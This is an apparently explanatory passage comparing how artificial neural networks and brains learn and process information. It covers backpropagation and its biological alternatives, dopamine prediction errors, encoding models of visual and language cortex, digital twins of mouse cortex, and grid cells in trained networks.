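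Yann LeCun, whose network for reading postcodes was described earlier, argued in 2024 that such comparisons leave out the senses. He estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. Much of that is repetition, since one moment looks much like the next, and a byte of video is less informative than a byte of text. Blind children learn to speak with far less visual input, so the extra bytes cannot fully explain how children learn language.

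Part of the explanation must lie in what evolution provides before birth. But the genome's 3 billion letters hold at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one. The genome can supply cell types, a rough wiring plan and rules by which synapses change, but the remaining detail has to come from experience.

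## Do artificial networks and brains learn in the same way?

Backpropagation trains nearly all large AI systems, and nobody has found it in a brain. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how single synapses change, but not how millions of these changes combine to make an animal better at something. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the example of a child who names a letter wrongly. The fault may lie in synapses in the visual areas, the speech areas or in between. The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out which synapses to change, and in which direction.

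### Backpropagation step by step

A simple example is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output unit. The input is 2. Each hidden unit multiplies it by a weight of 0.5, so both output 1. The output unit has a weight of 2 on the first hidden unit and −1 on the second, so the network's output is 2 − 1 = 1. The correct answer is 2, so the error (target minus output) is 1.

Backpropagation then computes an error term for each hidden unit, by multiplying the output error by the weight that connects the unit to the output. This gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the first hidden unit, which should become more active, and 1 × (−1) = −1 for the second, which should become less active. If the function f is curved, the procedure also multiplies by its slope, which is 1 here. Each weight then changes by

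Δw = η × (activity of the unit it comes from) × (error term of the unit it leads to)

where η, the learning rate, keeps the steps small. With η = 0.01, the four weights change as follows.

| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden unit | 0.5 | 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Input to second hidden unit | 0.5 | 0.01 × 2 × (−1) = −0.02 | 0.48 |
| First hidden unit to output | 2 | 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01 | 2.01 |
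| Second hidden unit to output | −1 | 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01 | −0.99 |

The hidden units now output 1.08 and 0.96, so the network outputs 2.01 × 1.08 − 0.99 × 0.96 = 1.22. The error has fallen from 1 to 0.78. In a deeper network, the procedure repeats the same multiplication for each earlier layer.

### Why it looks implausible in tissue

To find the first hidden unit's error term, backpropagation used the weight of 2 on a connection further along. A computer can look this number up, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction, and a neuron has no access to the strengths of the synapses that its axon makes on other cells. Molecules travel back along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly for this purpose (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016, *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*). A separate set of neurons could carry the errors back,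 but each of their synapses would have to keep matching a forward synapse as both changed. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

The errors also need signals separate from the activities. The second hidden unit has an activity of 1 and an error term of −1, and the weights leading to it must change according to its error term, not its activity. Neurons cannot send a negative number of spikes. Also, because a spike either happens or does not, it is unclear what would replace the slope of f.

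Timing is another difficulty. A computer calculates the network's output while recording every unit's activity, then sends the errors back and changes the weights. A brain receives new input constantly, and no known signal switches its neurons between these phases.

Early theories avoided all three difficulties by proposing that a neuromodulator signals to every neuron how well the whole brain has done. A synapse would then strengthen if its activity tended to coincide with success. This works in small networks, but as the number of neurons grows, each one's contribution becomes harder to distinguish from the others', and learning becomes very slow.

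### What changes a synapse

Hebb's rule, in its simplest form, changes a synapse by

Δw = η × (activity of the sending neuron) × (activity of the receiving neuron)

This is much like the formula for backpropagation, but with the receiving neuron's activity in place of its error term. In the example above, Hebb's rule would change the two weights on the output unit exactly as backpropagation did, because the output and the error were both 1. If the correct answer had been 0, backpropagation would have lowered both weights, but Hebb's rule would still have raised them, because on its own it strengthens whatever a network already does, whether or not the output is correct.

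Experiments in the 1990s showed that timing also matters. In cultured rat neurons, a synapse usually strengthened if the sending neuron spiked shortly before the receiving one, and weakened if it spiked shortly after. This is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In the usual formula, the size of the change is proportional to e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the interval between the spikes and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. If τ is 20 milliseconds, spikes 10 milliseconds apart produce 61 percent of the largest possible change, and spikes 40 milliseconds apart produce 14 percent. Most of the evidence comes from brain slices stimulated in precisely repeated patterns. According to *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns*, it is unclear whether the results hold for the much more variable activity of a living brain.

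Some synapses follow different rules. In the hippocampus, a region needed for new memories, a single long calcium event in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after it. As *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* explains, this strengthening requires neither repetition nor activity in both connected neurons at once. It could help an animal remember a place after one visit.

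A single neuron can also follow several learning rules. In a study published in *Science* in April 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on the upper dendrites tended to strengthen when active together with their neighbours, while those on the lower dendrites strengthened when active together with the cell's own spikes, as in Hebb's rule. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* contrasts this with artificial networks, which typically apply one set of rules throughout. The finding does not rule out something like backpropagation in the brain, which might need one part of the cell for errors and another for ordinary input.

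### Proposed substitutes for backpropagation

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the return path does not need copies of the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. Suppose the return weights in the example are 0.5 and 0.3 instead of 2 and −1. The hidden units' error terms are then 0.5 and 0.3, so the second has the wrong sign. The output still rises after one step, to 1.05, because the first hidden unit has more influence on it. In a network with one output, the return weights help if multiplying each by its forward weight and adding the results gives a positive number, as here: 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.3 = 0.7.

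Random weights fail this test about half the time at first, but the forward weights gradually change until they pass it. An error sent back through a return weight changes the hidden unit's activity in proportion to return weight × error. The forward weight from that unit changes in proportion to activity × error. The forward weight's change therefore includes a term proportional to return weight × error², which always has the same sign as the return weight. So the forward weights come to resemble the return weights, though not exactly.

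A network trained by feedback alignment misclassified 2.1 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4 percent for one trained by backpropagation. Feedback alignment's error rate rose only to 2.4 percent when Lillicrap and colleagues removed half the connections in each direction. But digits are an easy test, and in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that the method did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. So a network can in principle learn without exact copies of the weights, but feedback alignment may not be enough for a large brain.

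Predictive coding, an older theory of the visual cortex, offers an answer to the other two difficulties. It pairs each unit that represents something with an error unit, which computes the difference between the first unit's value and the value that the previous layer predicts. A hidden unit's value x changes over time as

dx/dt = −(its own error) + Σ (forward weight × error in the next layer)

Suppose someone fixes the output of the example network at the correct answer, 2. The hidden values then move from 1 and 1 and settle at about 1.33 and 0.83. Their errors are now ⅓ and −⅙, in the same 2 to −1 proportion as in backpropagation, although no separate program has calculated them. Each weight can then change by Hebb's rule, using the activity of the error unit. Without a target, all the errors settle at zero and the weights stay the same, so the network needs no signal to switch learning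 on and off.

Whittington and Bogacz acknowledge that neurons in the cortex do not have the one-to-one connections this pairing requires. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, designed a model that does not need them. It has error neurons in the upper layers of the cortex and neurons that represent the world in layer 5, and the two groups can differ in size. As evidence for error neurons, they cite recordings from humans, monkeys, mice and birds in which neurons respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected. The model also makes the testable prediction that noise added to the upper layers should disrupt learning much more than the same noise in layer 5. But it still uses firing rates instead of spikes, and it lets one neuron both excite and inhibit others, which real neurons rarely do.

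Researchers long treated the movement of the hidden values, from 1 to 1.33 in the example, as a flaw that made predictive coding an inexact copy of backpropagation. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that this movement is an advantage. Under the principle they call prospective configuration, activity first moves to where it should be after learning, and the weights then change to keep it there.

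Song and colleagues illustrate this with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day, it smells the salmon but can't hear the water because of an ear injury. In a network where one hidden unit predicts both, backpropagation lowers the expected sound partly by weakening the link from the sight of the river to that unit, which also lowers the expected smell. With prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity falls first. The smell is then under-predicted, so the weight for the smell rises to compensate. If all the weights and activities start at 1 and each method takes one step large enough to halve the expected sound, the expected smell drops to 0.71 with backpropagation and to 0.88 with prospective configuration.

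In simulations by Song and colleagues, networks that used prospective configuration forgot less than networks that used backpropagation when they alternated between two tasks, and learned better from one example at a time. Engineers usually average over many examples before they change the weights, which helps backpropagation considerably. Song and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which people moved a stick to a target against a force that pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. When people then met the "blue" force on a red background, they also changed how they moved on later blue trials. A small network with prospective configuration did the same, but one with backpropagation did not. This shows that prospective configuration could account for human learning, but Bayesian models had already explained the result, so it does not show that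 the brain uses prospective configuration.

### Error signals in the dendrites of mice

To look for error signals in an animal, researchers need to know which way each neuron should change, and in ordinary tasks nobody knows this. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing how each neuron would affect the task. They had eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex control the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of these neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the rest turned it away. The mouse received sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. All six mice improved over two weeks.

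Francioni and colleagues used calcium imaging to record each neuron near its cell body and further up its main dendrite. The two places usually lit up together, so the researchers measured whether the dendrite was brighter or dimmer than expected from the signal near the cell body. Dendrites were relatively bright when the error was falling in neurons that turned the pattern towards the target, and when it was rising in neurons that turned the pattern away. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups alike. When the researchers activated inhibitory neurons that act on these dendrites, the difference disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

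The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best evidence so far that neurons receive individual teaching signals, but it does not show that they receive them by backpropagation. The dendrites reflected how fast the error was changing, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues do not know whether the errors pass back from one stage of processing to the next, as backpropagation requires. They also do not know whether the signals change synapses or only guide activity in the moment. The signals were also faint. Using the last two seconds of a trial, a classifier could tell success from failure with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) found that dendrites and cell bodies carry different information in the frontal cortex too, while mice learn a movement.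 This supports the idea of a separate channel in the dendrites, but not any particular theory of what it carries.

### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

The closest known parallel between learning in AI and in brains concerns rewards. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, partly from psychologists' models of how animals learn to associate a signal with food. The method gives each situation s a value V(s), the future reward it predicts, and computes a prediction error at each step:

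δ = r + γV(s_next) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) then changes by αδ, where α is a learning rate.

Suppose a light is always followed by juice worth 1, and γ is 1. Before learning, all values are 0, and the juice produces an error of 1. After learning, the light has a value of 1. Its unexpected appearance now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, while the expected juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

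Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much this way, as Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). At first the neurons fired when the monkey received juice. After training, they fired at the signal that came before the juice and no longer responded to the juice itself. When the juice did not arrive, their firing rate dropped below its usual level at the moment the juice was due.

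A later refinement came from AI. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A learner that adjusts its estimate at the same rate after good and bad surprises settles on about 5. One that adjusts four times as much after good surprises as after bad ones settles on 8, and one with the opposite bias settles on 2. A group of learners with different biases represents the range of possible rewards as well as their average. AI researchers had found that this method improved game-playing programs, and in 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported signs of it in the dopamine neurons of mice. The same size of reward registered as better than expected in some neurons and worse than expected in others. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes a similar pattern in the cortex of primates, and according to Neuroscience News, two further studies in *Nature* indicate that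 dopamine neurons also represent when rewards are likely to come.

Recent experiments have challenged the standard model, in which more pairings of a signal and a reward in the same time should produce more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a 2026 study in mice, found instead that the amount learned from each pairing is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse given six rewards in an hour, one every ten minutes, would therefore learn about as much as a mouse given sixty, one every minute. The study's explanation is that after a reward, the brain looks back for what probably caused it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in a model of this kind, dopamine signals that an event may be a cause, not that a prediction was wrong.

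Other results favour the standard theory. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced natural rewards with light that stimulated the axons of dopamine neurons in mice, to test whether the surrounding circuit carries out the steps of the algorithm. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported that the finding strengthens the prediction-error model. But dopamine probably has more than one role. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found that some dopamine signals reflect how unexpected an action is, regardless of the reward it brings. These signals could help form habits.

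Even if the standard theory is right, it describes only part of learning. An AI system that learns from rewards normally uses backpropagation to turn the prediction error into a separate change for each weight, but dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once. Mark Harnett, who led the mouse study of dendrites, told MIT that learning this way works but is inefficient, because all the neurons basically get the same signal.

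### What animals inherit

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to wiring that the genome specifies, not to clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

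In his evolutionary argument, Zador compares two species that reach the same level of skill as adults. One is born with 98 percent of this skill, and the other is born with 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will usually outcompete the second, because more of its young survive to reproduce. Learning is worth the delay when the environment varies too much for inherited behaviour to work. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, which suggests that they inherit the ability to make maps and use it to learn each new place.

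The genome is too small to list each of a mammal's synapses, so animals must inherit rules for wiring a brain instead. Zador calculates that a full list for a human would take about 37 bits per synapse, which adds up to some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. He suggests that this bottleneck may be useful because it favours rules that work in many situations.

A language model needs vastly more text than a child, but it starts from random weights, so its training also has to do work that evolution did for the child. Zador suggests that the training of artificial networks could equally be called "supervised evolution", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, to evolution in a 2025 interview. Pretraining happens before a copy of the model starts work, just as evolution happens before an individual starts its life.

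But evolution and pretraining pass on very different things. Each copy of Llama 3.1 405B inherits every weight, which comes to 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, over 1,000 times as much as the human genome can hold. Pretraining also teaches a model facts that no child inherits, such as the capital of Peru, so it resembles schooling as well as evolution.

### Learning after training

Animals keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. (The synapses in current models of the fly brain do not change either.) A language model can still pick up a new word or follow a new rule within a conversation, because the earlier text changes the activity of its units, and so its later outputs, without changing its weights. The effect is lost when the conversation ends, unless other software saves notes and adds them to later conversations.

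A person with damage to the hippocampus can be in a partly similar position. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953 to treat epilepsy, he could hold a conversation but remembered almost nothing of it later. Synapses elsewhere in his brain were still changing, though, and over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

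Developers can continue to train a model, but new material tends to overwrite what the model learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does something similar. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, whose synapses change slowly enough to preserve older knowledge. Neurons in a sleeping rat's hippocampus repeat patterns of activity from the day before, and in experiments, interrupting this replay impairs the rat's memory of where it found food.

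## Do artificial networks process information as neural circuits do?

A network can learn differently from a brain and still process pictures or words in a similar way. For about a decade, researchers have mainly tested for this similarity by measuring how well the units of a trained network predict recordings from neurons. The predictions are often good, but researchers disagree about whether this means the network and the brain work alike.

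### Predicting neurons from units

Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to an animal or person, and record the activity of both. They then fit a weighted sum of the network units' outputs to each recorded neuron's response. Neuroscientists call the result an encoding model. The network's own weights stay fixed, so only the weights in these sums are fitted to the brain data.

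Suppose a network has two units, with outputs u₁ and u₂. For three pictures, u₁ is 1, 0 and 1, u₂ is 0, 1 and 1, and a neuron spikes 4, 2 and 6 times. The sum 4u₁ + 2u₂ matches all three responses. A proper test checks the same sum against the neuron's responses to pictures that were not used in the fitting.

| New picture | u₁ | u₂ | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
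| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The correlation between predicted and recorded spikes is 0.87. Its square, about 0.75, is the share of the variance that the model explains. No model could explain all of it, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. Researchers repeat pictures to estimate the noise ceiling, the largest share any model could explain. If the ceiling is 0.80, the model explains 0.75/0.80, or 94 percent, of the explainable variance.

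Testing on new items is essential because real networks have so many units. The language model GPT2-XL represents each sentence with 1,600 numbers in each layer, and one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences. With more numbers than sentences, some weighted sum of those numbers will fit almost any set of responses, including random ones.

Another method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitting. It checks whether pairs of pictures that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other. If a brain responds similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a car, a matching network should too.

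### Object recognition in monkeys and networks

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues applied the first method to two macaque monkeys. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and from 128 sites in V4, which supplies most of IT's input. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of animals, cars, faces and other objects, shown at varied sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds.

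Yamins and colleagues tested thousands of convolutional networks on the same pictures and found that those that recognised objects better also predicted responses in IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks that a search had selected for recognition. The best network had four layers and recognised objects as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model, and its third layer predicted 51.7 percent in V4. A hypothetical model given only the category of each object predicted IT less well, so a shared ability to tell categories apart, such as cars and faces, does not fully explain the match.

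These predictions are accurate enough to use in experiments. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design unnatural patterns that made V4 neurons in monkeys fire more than natural pictures did. The results also suggested that whenever engineers built better networks, neuroscientists would get better models of vision without extra work. Brain-Score, an online benchmark, now ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour from many experiments.

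For some years the scores rose with the networks' accuracy. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this stopped once networks correctly classified about 70 percent of the photographs in ImageNet. At that point the best of them explained about half of the variance in IT, and more accurate networks have since done worse. Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on a different set of recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted IT only as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

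To find out why, Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most influenced each network. The closest network captured about half the variance in people's choices. The more accurate a network was, the more it relied on other clues, such as backgrounds and even watermarks. Networks trained to use the same parts of a picture as people also predicted IT activity better. The decline therefore results from training networks only for accuracy, rather than from a limit of artificial networks in general.

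Newer networks do worse on some tests, but not on all of them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with recordings from ten people who watched short video clips. The recordings used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 and trained to predict hidden parts of videos, had the highest scores overall. The experiment differed from that of Linsley and colleagues in the network's training, the use of moving pictures and the coarser recordings, and any of these may explain why V-JEPA 2 did well.

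### Language models and recordings from people

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues extended the method to language. They compared 43 models with three sets of recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, signals from electrodes on the brains of people reading single sentences, and fMRI from people listening to stories. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached nearly 100 percent of the noise ceiling on the first two and 32 percent on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.44), but models that were better at other language tasks did not. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

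A score of 100 percent means that a model has reached the noise ceiling. For the passages, that ceiling was a correlation of only 0.32, whose square is about 0.10. A model can therefore score 100 percent while leaving about 90 percent of the variation in the recordings unexplained, because the method counts that part as noise.

A larger problem is that Schrimpf and colleagues picked their test sentences at random. fMRI signals change slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar recordings whatever they mean, and random selection often put a sentence in the test set and its neighbours in the data used to fit the model. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a model that used only how close sentences were within the same passage, with no information about language. When test sentences were picked at random,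 this model scored higher than GPT2-XL.

Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages and checked how much of GPT2-XL's success simpler features could explain. The table gives their results for the two experiments in the passage data.

| Features, added one after another | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| A fixed set of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
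| Separate numbers for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

So most of the match came from the words in a sentence, its length and its position. Very little depended on how GPT2-XL combines words in context, which is what makes it a good language model. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found surprisingly high scores for models with random weights, and suggested that the models' design was itself somewhat brain-like. But sentence length and position accounted for at least 98 percent of those scores. On the story recordings, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

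These findings come from three fairly small datasets, and Feghhi and colleagues note that complex features might matter more in experiments with many hours of recordings per person. With such data, Richard Antonello and colleagues found in 2023 that predictions improved steadily as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. But a larger model also produces more numbers for each word, so there are more variables to fit to the brain recordings. A review, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), describes a study that corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. The advantage of larger models then shrank or even reversed. The review also cites evidence that some linguistic properties contribute to the match.

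Greta Tuckute and colleagues found further support for a genuine match in 2024. They used GPT2-XL to choose new sentences that should activate the brain's language areas very strongly or very weakly, and the sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. Matches also appear in brain regions where one would expect them. In *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), language models matched the temporal and prefrontal regions better than the primary visual areas, while vision models did relatively better towards the back of the brain, where visual areas lie.

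The cause of the match is less clear. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reported that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If both systems mainly predict words, the layers that best match the brain should be those most closely tied to how surprising each word is. They were not, which counts against Schrimpf and colleagues' explanation. The match may instead come mostly from the meanings of individual words.

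The most negative result comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), which required a model to do better than a series of controls, such as random numbers that drift as slowly as the recordings, or the model's own outputs shifted in time. The model also had to reproduce the relations between brain areas and be nearly as similar to a brain recording as two brain recordings are to each other. None of the 146 comparisons met all of these requirements. The test can detect some real similarities, because repeated recordings in one dataset passed the part about relations between areas. But in another dataset, recordings from different people failed that part when compared with each other, so a model's failure there is weak evidence that it differs from a brain.

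### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Researchers can also train a network directly on neural recordings to make a digital twin that predicts how particular neurons respond. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built one for the mouse visual cortex from more than 900 minutes of calcium imaging. Eight mice watched natural videos while the researchers recorded about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas.

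The twin has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out how the screen looks to the mouse. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, because the visual cortex responds differently when a mouse is active or alert. The largest part, the core, combines convolutional layers with an LSTM and turns the video into features that change over time. The readout predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of 512 features at one place in the image.

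All eight mice shared the same core. To test whether it had learned something general, Wang and colleagues froze it and fitted only the other parts to new mice. Less than 30 minutes of video per mouse was then enough for a typical score above 0.65, whereas a model trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. (The score is a correlation divided by its noise ceiling, so 0.65 corresponds to about 42 percent of the explainable variance.)

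The twin also predicted responses to artificial stimuli absent from its training, such as flashing dots and drifting striped patches. With 16 minutes of natural-video data from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on the patches. Among the 11 percent of neurons most selective for the angle of a pattern, the twin's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. The readout weights also contained some information about anatomy. In a mouse whose cortex the MICrONS project later mapped, a classifier used these weights to choose among 11 cell types and was right 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for guessing.

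This twin is a simulation, not an emulation. Its predicted neurons have no connections to each other, so deleting one would not affect the others, whereas in a mouse the loss of a neuron changes the input to every cell it contacts. The core carries out the steps from video to response, and its units do not represent particular cells. The twin covers only some of the excitatory neurons in part of the brain, and its data came from about six or seven measurements a second, far too few to show single spikes. It therefore meets none of the criteria that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation.

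A twin can be useful without being an emulation. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used such models to screen more than a million images per neuron, far more than an animal could view in an experiment. The study's main stated limitation is that its conclusions rest on predicted responses, not measured ones. A twin is also least certain in situations unlike those in the recordings, which is where it would be most useful. Wang and colleagues recorded mice with their heads held still in front of a screen, so the model may not apply to a mouse exploring a field.

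### From good predictions to shared mechanisms

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that a network may predict a brain's responses without working as the brain does. They borrow Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin's example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict what a mechanical clock will show although it contains a chip instead of gears. They object to benchmarks that average results over many pictures without testing which features of a picture produce the match between network and brain. For example, one experiment in Brain-Score compares photographs with line drawings to find out how much shape matters, but the benchmark averages the results for the two.

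Controlled experiments can reveal differences that such averages hide. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People usually saw a cat, but networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify it as an elephant. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with cat fur, so a network that relies mainly on texture can still predict the responses of a brain that relies mainly on shape.

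Clearly different networks also get similar prediction scores. Colin Conwell and colleagues reported this in 2024, and Höfling and colleagues found the same with videos. In most visual areas, several networks scored about as well as the best one. These included CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and a network trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. With the weighted-sum method, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

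One explanation is that a few coarse distinctions, shared by brains and networks, account for much of the score. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) supports this. Language models given only written captions matched activity in parts of the visual cortex, mainly because of scenes with people or animals. These models never process the image, so they cannot share the brain's way of recognising an animal in it.

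Höfling and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which compares the pattern of a network's prediction scores across several brain areas with the pattern found between people. Suppose activity in one person's V1, the first visual area of the cortex, predicts another person's V1, V4 and MT (an area that responds to motion) with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A network that scores 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15 has nearly the same pattern. A network that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 predicts V1 equally well but has a different pattern. In the actual recordings, the patterns were very similar from person to person, but even the top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them.

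The arrangement of layers is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 2014. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI data from V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area predicted the activity accurately without building the later areas' representations from those of the earlier areas. The visual cortex may still work in stages, but we cannot infer that from a good prediction score.

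Several researchers defended the networks in replies to Bowers and colleagues. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that the networks offer a general framework for studying many psychological findings together. Anderson, Storrs and Fleming (2023), in *Where do the hypotheses come from?*, agreed with the criticism of benchmarks but described a controlled test that a network had passed. People misjudge how glossy a surface is when its shape or lighting changes. A network trained on the correct answers did not predict people's judgements, but one trained only to summarise and predict pictures made the same errors as people. This is better evidence of a shared process than a high average score, because the network reproduced a specific human mistake it had not been trained to make.

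In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues took this criticism further. They argued that networks readily learn rules that no human language has, such as rules based on a word's position in the sentence rather than on grammar. People can learn such rules too, but brain scans suggest that they treat them as puzzles, without the activity in Broca's area seen when they learn a real language. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about networks and found that GPT-2 learned a range of impossible languages less well than English. This makes the contrast between networks and people less sharp than Bever and colleagues suggested, though GPT-2's difficulties may have a different cause from people's.

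### Grid cells in trained networks

A network that developed the same components as a known brain circuit, without anyone designing them, would be more convincing. The best-known candidates are grid cells, which May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues described in rats in 2005. These neurons lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the rat is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells, in the hippocampus, typically fire at only one or a few places.

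Grid cells probably help with path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Someone who walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away. Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, trained an LSTM to do this in 2018. At each step the network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat and had to produce the activity that simulated place cells and direction-sensitive cells would have at the new position. About a quarter of the 512 units in the layer before the output developed grid-like maps. The team then built the network into a program that explored virtual mazes, and it helped the program take shortcuts when new routes opened.

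Many took this as a sign that brains have grid cells because path integration requires them. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with various designs. Most learned to track their position, but only about a tenth of those developed anything that could count as a grid cell. The result depended heavily on how the researchers had defined the simulated place cells.

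The mathematics of a grid explains why. Adding three waves of the same length, whose directions differ by 60 degrees, produces a triangular lattice:

g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

Here x is the position, and each k gives the direction and length of one wave. If the waves are 40 centimetres long, the peaks of the lattice are about 46 centimetres apart. A network will settle on such a pattern only if something in its training favours one wavelength over the others. A simulated place cell that is active in one spot and suppressed in a ring around it favours one wavelength because it responds most to waves that fit the spot and the ring. A place cell with a plain bump of activity responds most to the longest waves, so it does not set a particular spacing.

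Schaeffer and colleagues objected that real place cells are not known to have such a ring, and that the programmer chooses the ring's width, which sets the spacing of the grid. Rats have groups of grid cells with several distinct spacings, but the networks tended to produce only one. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked out much of this theory in 2019, replied that the theory already predicted which networks would develop grids and which would not. Both sides therefore accept that path integration alone does not produce grids. The trained networks show one way grids can arise, but they are poor evidence for why brains have them, because the networks' grids depend partly on the researchers' choices.

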